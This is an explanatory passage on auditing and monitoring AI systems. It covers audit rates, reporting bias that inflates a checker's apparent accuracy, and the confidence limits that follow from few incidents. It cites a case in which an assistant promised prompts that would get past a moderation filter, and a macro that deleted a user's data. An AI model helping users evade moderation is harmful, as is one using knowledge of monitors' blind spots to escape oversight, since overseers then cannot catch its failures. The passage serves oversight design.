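In the running example, random human audits would deter hardly anyone on their own. With 100 audits a day, each passed case has a 1 in 9,900 chance of review, so the penalty would have to be about 9,900 times the gain to deter misconduct. Raising the chance to 10% would require about 99,000 reviews a day. The company could review 10% of a small group of sensitive cases, though. For example, if 200 agent sessions a day involved access to the monitoring system, reviewers could read 20 of them at random.

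### What can user and employee reports establish?

Reports from users and employees don't depend on the checker's scores, so they can expose a miss that audits might take years to find. Some of these signals are indirect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote one that removed entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user complained about losing everything.

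A signal that doubles the chance of a violation is a fairly weak guide to where to audit. By comparison, the second checker's flag in the running example raises the chance of harm about eighty-fold. Mood is also a poor guide to misuse, because a user who gets the harmful help he wanted has no reason to complain. In another of Sheahan's examples, the user became frustrated because the assistant had promised that its prompts would get past a moderation filter, and they didn't. If the prompts had worked, there might have been no sign of a problem.

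Reports tend to make a checker look better than it is. Suppose half of all harmful cases are blatant and half are subtle, and the checker catches 95% of the blatant ones and 50% of the subtle ones, or 72.5% overall. People report 20% of the blatant cases but only 2% of the subtle ones. When the company looks up the reported cases in its records, it will find that the checker had flagged 91% of them. Reweighting can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely each case was to be reported.

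Having few known incidents also limits what can be concluded about a monitor. OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but if they had reported only twenty, we could be 95% confident only that the monitor catches at least 86% of such incidents.

A confirmed report of a missed case is much stronger evidence, because it proves that the checker can fail in that way. The company can then search the traffic that the checker passed for similar cases and audit them heavily, as it would cases where two checkers disagree. A report may arrive weeks after the harm, so the company would have to keep records of passed cases long enough to search them.
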